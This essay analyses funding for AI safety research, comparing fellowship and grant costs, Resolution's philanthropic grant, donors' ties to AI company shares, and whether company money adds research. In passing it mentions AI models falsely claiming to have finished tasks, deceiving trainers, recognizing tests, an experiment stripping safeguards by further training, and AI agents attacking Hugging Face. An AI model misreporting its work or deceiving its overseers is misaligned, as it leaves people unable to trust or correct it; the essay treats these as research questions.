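An Anthropic fellow in the United States costs about $127,000 at 2026 rates, made up of a $66,600 stipend over 17.3 weeks and $60,000 for computing. A fellow in Britain costs about $113,000 because the stipend there is £2,310 a week.

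Two hundred fellows would cost about $25 million at the current American rate, or $23 million at the lower rates of the first cohort. Neither figure includes mentors' time. If a mentor cost Anthropic $1 million a year (an invented figure) and gave each fellow two hours of a 50-hour week, that would add about $13,000 per fellow, or less than $3 million for all 200.

| Award | Amount | Length | Amount per month |
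|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic fellowship, 2026 | $127,000 | 4 months | $32,000 |
| Fast Grant for a graduate student | $150,000 | 1 year | $12,500 |
| Average Fast Grant | $200,000 | 1 to 2 years | $8,000 to $17,000 |
| Average Alignment Project award | About $600,000 | – | – |

Anthropic pays the most per month but for the shortest time, which suits experiments. A theorist would rather have the same money spread over a longer period and would have little use for the computing budget, which is almost half of the total.

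If a university pays $150,000 a year for a postdoctoral researcher, including benefits and overheads, an average Fast Grant would cover one researcher for 16 months. An average Alignment Project award would cover two researchers for two years, which is enough for a serious attempt at a hard proof.

These are small sums for the companies. OpenAI's $7.5 million for the Alignment Project equaled a little over three hours of its revenue in 2025, when revenue was running at about $20 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, its revenue had reached about $10 billion in three months, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. At that rate, the grant equaled about an hour and 40 minutes of revenue.

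CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI will spend $45 billion more than it takes in in 2026, largely because of computing costs. The company could still afford a grant larger than $7.5 million, which is about one six-thousandth of that shortfall.

A comparison with in-house safety spending would be more useful than one with revenue. OpenAI wrote in its grant announcement that it invests heavily in alignment and safety research, but gave no amount. The best-known public figure for computing is its 2023 promise of 20 percent to the Superalignment team, which reportedly received 1 to 2 percent. If a company spent $10 billion a year on computing and gave 1 percent of it to safety research, that would be $100 million a year, 13 times OpenAI's one-time grant. If the in-house figure were only $10 million, the grant would be a major part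 of the company's safety research spending.

### How long a theoretical program takes

Anthropic's fellowship lasts four months, with a possible extension. OpenAI's lasts 144 days, a little under five months. The Fast Grants lasted one to two years, and awards from the multi-agent call will too.

Theory usually takes longer. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, now one of the Alignment Project's advisers, and two colleagues introduced interactive proofs, in which a checker with limited computing power questions a much more powerful prover. Computer scientists took about five years to work out exactly which problems such a checker can handle, and much longer to build practical systems on the idea. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed debate, which applies similar reasoning to AI. Eight years later, no one has proved that training a neural network by debate will make it safe.

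A long program can also run out of money while it is going well. A five-year program funded two years at a time needs two renewals, and if each has a 60 percent chance, the chance of getting both is 36 percent. After a refusal, a professor with a permanent post can keep working because the university pays her salary, but a postdoctoral researcher usually has to find another job.

Some long shots need much less time. The fellows who discovered subliminal learning had an odd idea that they could test quickly. Suppose a fellow spends a month learning the tools, about ten weeks testing five ideas, and two weeks writing up. If each idea has a 2 percent chance of a surprising result, she has about a 10 percent chance of finding at least one. Two hundred such fellows would find about 20 surprising results in total.

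Researchers on short fellowships would probably not find a proof that takes one person two years, however many of them tried. Each new fellow would first have to learn what the last one knew, including the unpublished failed attempts. Short fellowships can therefore support long shots made up of quick, separate tests, but not those that require one person to build up understanding over a long time.

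A two-year grant could still be too long if much more capable AI arrives soon. Resolution, the nonprofit that looks for principled reasons to trust AI systems, thinks superintelligence may be only a few years away and hopes AI can speed up the theoretical work. Its founders point out that AI models recently helped settle a well-known conjecture of the mathematician Paul Erdős. But that conjecture was already clearly stated, whereas much of the difficulty in alignment is deciding what to prove. Resolution concedes that models are still worse at this than the best human researchers.

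### Which questions need a company's help

With API credits, a researcher can measure, for example, how often a company's released model falsely claims to have finished a task. But she cannot find out what in the model or its training data led to the false claims, and the company may withdraw the model before anyone repeats her experiment.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, allow her to do more. She can read and change the model's internal activity and train it further. Credits from Thinking Machines Lab, worth up to $50,000, pay for the further training. The lab suggests several experiments:

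- Train a model to find and repair security flaws, then measure how much better it has also become at attacking computers.
- Teach a model planning, the use of tools and some specialist knowledge separately, then test whether it combines them into harmful behavior that nobody showed it.
- Try to remove a model's safeguards by further training, to find out whether a dangerous ability is missing or merely suppressed.

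The lab also welcomes evidence that no safeguard can survive such training. A general proof would be a long shot, and it would matter to every company that releases open-weight models. The credits would help a researcher look for counterexamples, but somebody else would have to pay her while she worked on the proof.

The next table gives the least access that would probably be enough for six questions.

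| Question | Access needed |
|---|---|
| Can a limited checker always catch a hidden fault? | None |
| How often does a released model falsely claim to have finished a job? | API credits |
| Does training a model in one bad habit cause others? | An open-weight model and computing for further training |
| Which internal states come before a lie? | An open-weight model, or internal access for a company's best model |
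| When during training does a leading model learn to recognize tests? | Versions saved during training |
| Does a new optimizer make the results of large training runs predictable? | A large training run |

Outsiders can start on the last two questions with small models, but the results may not apply to large ones. Even the training method can matter. Subliminal learning, for example, disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained the whole model. More grant money would only partly solve this. Resolution says in the announcement of its $160 million grant that it will buy computing for small and medium experiments but "no large training runs".

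Access also requires security. Resolution expects companies to keep some of their best models private for long periods and to share them only with groups that can protect them. If adequate security cost $2 million a year, a small university team could not pay for it, since that is more than three times an average Alignment Project award. A group spending $36 million a year could pay for it with about 6 percent of its budget.

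If research needs frontier models, OpenAI keeps it in-house, but OpenAI also decides who may use those models. Even its safety fellows get no internal access, presumably partly for security.

A company could help outside researchers without giving them direct access to its models. Suppose a theorist predicts that a model learns to deceive its trainers suddenly, at a point she can calculate. An employee could run her test on versions of the model saved during training and send her one graph. This might take the employee a few days, and it could save the theorist a year of work on a false assumption. Promising theorists ten such tests a year might help them more than another million dollars in credits.

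### Resolution and other funders

The largest recent award for this kind of long shot came from a philanthropy. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $160 million to Resolution, which had launched a month earlier. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Of the total, $52 million is conditional. The remaining $108 million is 14 times what OpenAI gave the Alignment Project, and about three times that project's whole fund.

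Resolution will use the money partly to look for guarantees that an AI system becomes safe enough if it trains for long enough on enough data. Mathematicians have proved similar results for some simpler learning systems, but Resolution does not expect to prove them for neural networks. It plans instead to prove them under certain assumptions about training, then make real training resemble those assumptions as closely as possible.

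It also aims to combine theories that are incomplete on their own. For instance, a theory of how neural networks learn might show when in training a small intervention would have the largest effect, but not which behavior to encourage. Scalable oversight could help with that. A proof that honest debate is the best strategy for two AI systems is useless if training never leads them to that strategy. A theory of learning might show whether it does.

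Resolution is also betting heavily on automation. AI agents can produce far more experiments and arguments than people can check, and many will look like progress but won't be. The founders think theory can filter these out, because even an informal proof can rule out an approach that would otherwise take hundreds of experiments to reject. But the proofs will describe simplified systems, so the researchers will still need experiments. The founders are not confident that automation will work in time.

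The plan needs far more money than a university grant provides. Resolution hopes to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. If the $108 million paid for an average of 45 people for three years, that would be $800,000 per person per year, including computing. This is more than the average Alignment Project award for a whole project.

Its founders considered joining an AI company, which would have given them easier access to models. They decided against it because they may find that alignment is much harder than companies hope, and that would be easier to say loudly from outside. They also believe that safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that urgent work on current models would draw them away from their own research. Irving worked at two of these companies, so he knows that pressure firsthand, though he also has an interest in promoting his new organization.

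Resolution's researchers will talk constantly, because groups that exchange ideas only every six months would have few chances to learn from one another before superintelligence arrives. But a large group in constant contact can come to share a mistake. Resolution plans to give its research directors a lot of independence, which should help, but a field that also has 60 scattered university projects is still safer than one with only a large theory group.

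Resolution also competes for a small number of experienced people. Several of its founders left the UK AISI team that ran the Alignment Project, which can only make a second round harder to organize. Berger told the journalist Ben Smith that government AI institutes have struggled to keep staff (*Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, 2026). Resolution does not currently plan to train beginners, so it will depend partly on programs such as Anthropic's to train them.

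Other independent groups have raised large sums. Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyze the breach. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports commitments to FAR.AI, another safety group, from Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. An organization with several years of funding can try a long shot without risking everyone's job, though neither sum is only for long shots.

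### How far philanthropy depends on AI companies

Philanthropic money may become less independent of the AI companies than it looks. Smith cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors gave away a tenth of that each year, or $37 billion, one percent of their annual giving would be ten times the Alignment Project's entire fund.

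Anthropic has since gone public. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 percent of its shares, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity. Investors expect OpenAI to go public in 2027.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". This is too strong as a description of grants so far, though more convincing as a forecast. Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, whose fortune comes from Facebook, and Coefficient funded both Redwood and Resolution before Anthropic's listing.

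Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that two of the older major donors to AI safety, Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, also have much of their wealth tied to AI. Chen asked several people how likely the leading AI companies were to lose, say, 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One relayed Claude's estimate of 10 percent but would have guessed higher.

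A crash could end a five-year program in its second year. But AI progress would probably slow too, giving the remaining researchers more time, and one of Chen's commenters suggested that safety funding might matter less then. A funder can also reduce the risk by selling shares early and setting aside the full cost of a program at the start.

Donors who keep their shares in AI companies have a conflict of interest. A proof that no current training method can make a highly capable model safe could lower the share price of every AI company. A foundation that holds such shares might still fund the search for that proof, but its trustees would have a financial reason to hope the search failed. Coefficient's current donors can ignore this conflict more easily than most, since they did not make their fortune by founding an AI company.

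### What the OpenAI Foundation funds

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could easily pay for every program in this field. Its stake in the company was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, with $140.2 billion in equity and the rest in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). One thousandth of that stake would cover Resolution's entire grant.

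The OpenAI Foundation spent little on alignment until recently. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that in 2024 the foundation gave $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research. In 2025 it made about $41 million in grants, but $40.5 million of that went to 208 nonprofits through a program for community organizations, leaving roughly half a million dollars for everything else.

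The OpenAI Foundation's giving rose sharply in 2026. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). Early announcements included $100 million for life sciences and $250 million for research on jobs and the economy. In June, Zaremba, who runs the foundation's AI resilience program, wrote that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants.

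The resilience program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effect of AI on young people, and the safety of AI models. If each received an equal share of the $130 million, model safety would get about $33 million, slightly less than the Alignment Project's total funding. But Zaremba's plans for model safety also include independent testing and public systems for checking models in use, so alignment research would get only part of that share. He named no recipients.

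Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving alignment, and that he now considers alignment only one part of the problem. He told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, "There is no way to align fire", and argued that society has to withstand the consequences of AI as it does those of fire. This is a reasonable argument for funding better disease detection, which would help whether or not a model caused the outbreak. It justifies neglecting alignment theory less well, because a highly capable model that worked against people could get around their defenses as fire cannot.

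The OpenAI Foundation may yet fund more theory. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a theorist who helped develop debate and founded the Alignment Research Center, joined its board. The latest news on its website that month also covered health data, voice technology and forecasts for small farmers, but included no list of alignment grants. If it publishes one, the share going to mathematicians and other theorists would show whether it intends to pay for the long shots that OpenAI says outsiders should attempt.

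### Whether company money adds work

Company money adds research only if the research would not have happened without it. OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project probably meets this test, because it was enough for about 12 more projects in a funding round that had more good proposals than money to fund them.

Some of those 12 teams might have done the work without the award. Suppose three would have found another funder and three would have worked more slowly on their university salaries. OpenAI's money would then have added six projects that would not otherwise have happened, at a cost of about £930,000 each, and sped up three more. A result in 2027 instead of 2030 may be in time to influence how companies train a dangerous model.

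The awards can also take people away from other work. If a professor gives up a promising project on monitoring AI agents to accept a grant for game theory, the field has only swapped one project for another. Resolution's founders consider experienced researchers one of the main shortages in the field, and money alone does not produce more of them. Company fellowships may add more researchers than grants do, because they bring in people who have never worked on safety.

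The fellows' individual projects probably add less. Anthropic's employees were already working on many of the same subjects and might have done some of the projects themselves. The circuit-tracing software, for instance, mainly gave people a better version of something they would have had anyway. Projects that aren't on the company's roadmap are more likely to depend on outside money, because no team there plans to do them.

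Outside researchers may depend less on company money now that Resolution exists. It plans to pass some of its grant on to other researchers, and a theorist whom OpenAI turned down in 2024 has more places to apply today. A company that wanted to add the most to what other funders provide would look for projects that philanthropic funders had rejected, or offer help only a company can give, such as a test on an unreleased model.

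The Alignment Project could measure part of its grants' effect without running another round. In two or three years, UK AISI could ask every shortlisted team, funded or not, whether it had worked on its proposed question, who had paid, and what its members would otherwise have done. Comparing all the winners with all the losers would exaggerate the effect, because the winners probably had better proposals. Comparing the 12 teams that only just won with the 12 that only just lost would be fairer.

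Suppose eight of the 12 applicants who narrowly won funding did the work they proposed, compared with three of the 12 who narrowly missed it. The awards would seem to have added about five projects. But even if the money made no difference, the winners would lead by at least that much about one time in 20, so several funds would need to combine their records to tell whether the awards helped.

Anthropic could do the same with applicants who narrowly missed a fellowship, and record how many were working on safety a year later. Companies could also publish their in-house and outside safety spending each year, using a consistent method. If a company's outside grants rose by $10 million while its in-house safety spending fell by $30 million, the grants would not have made up for the cut, however good the individual projects were.
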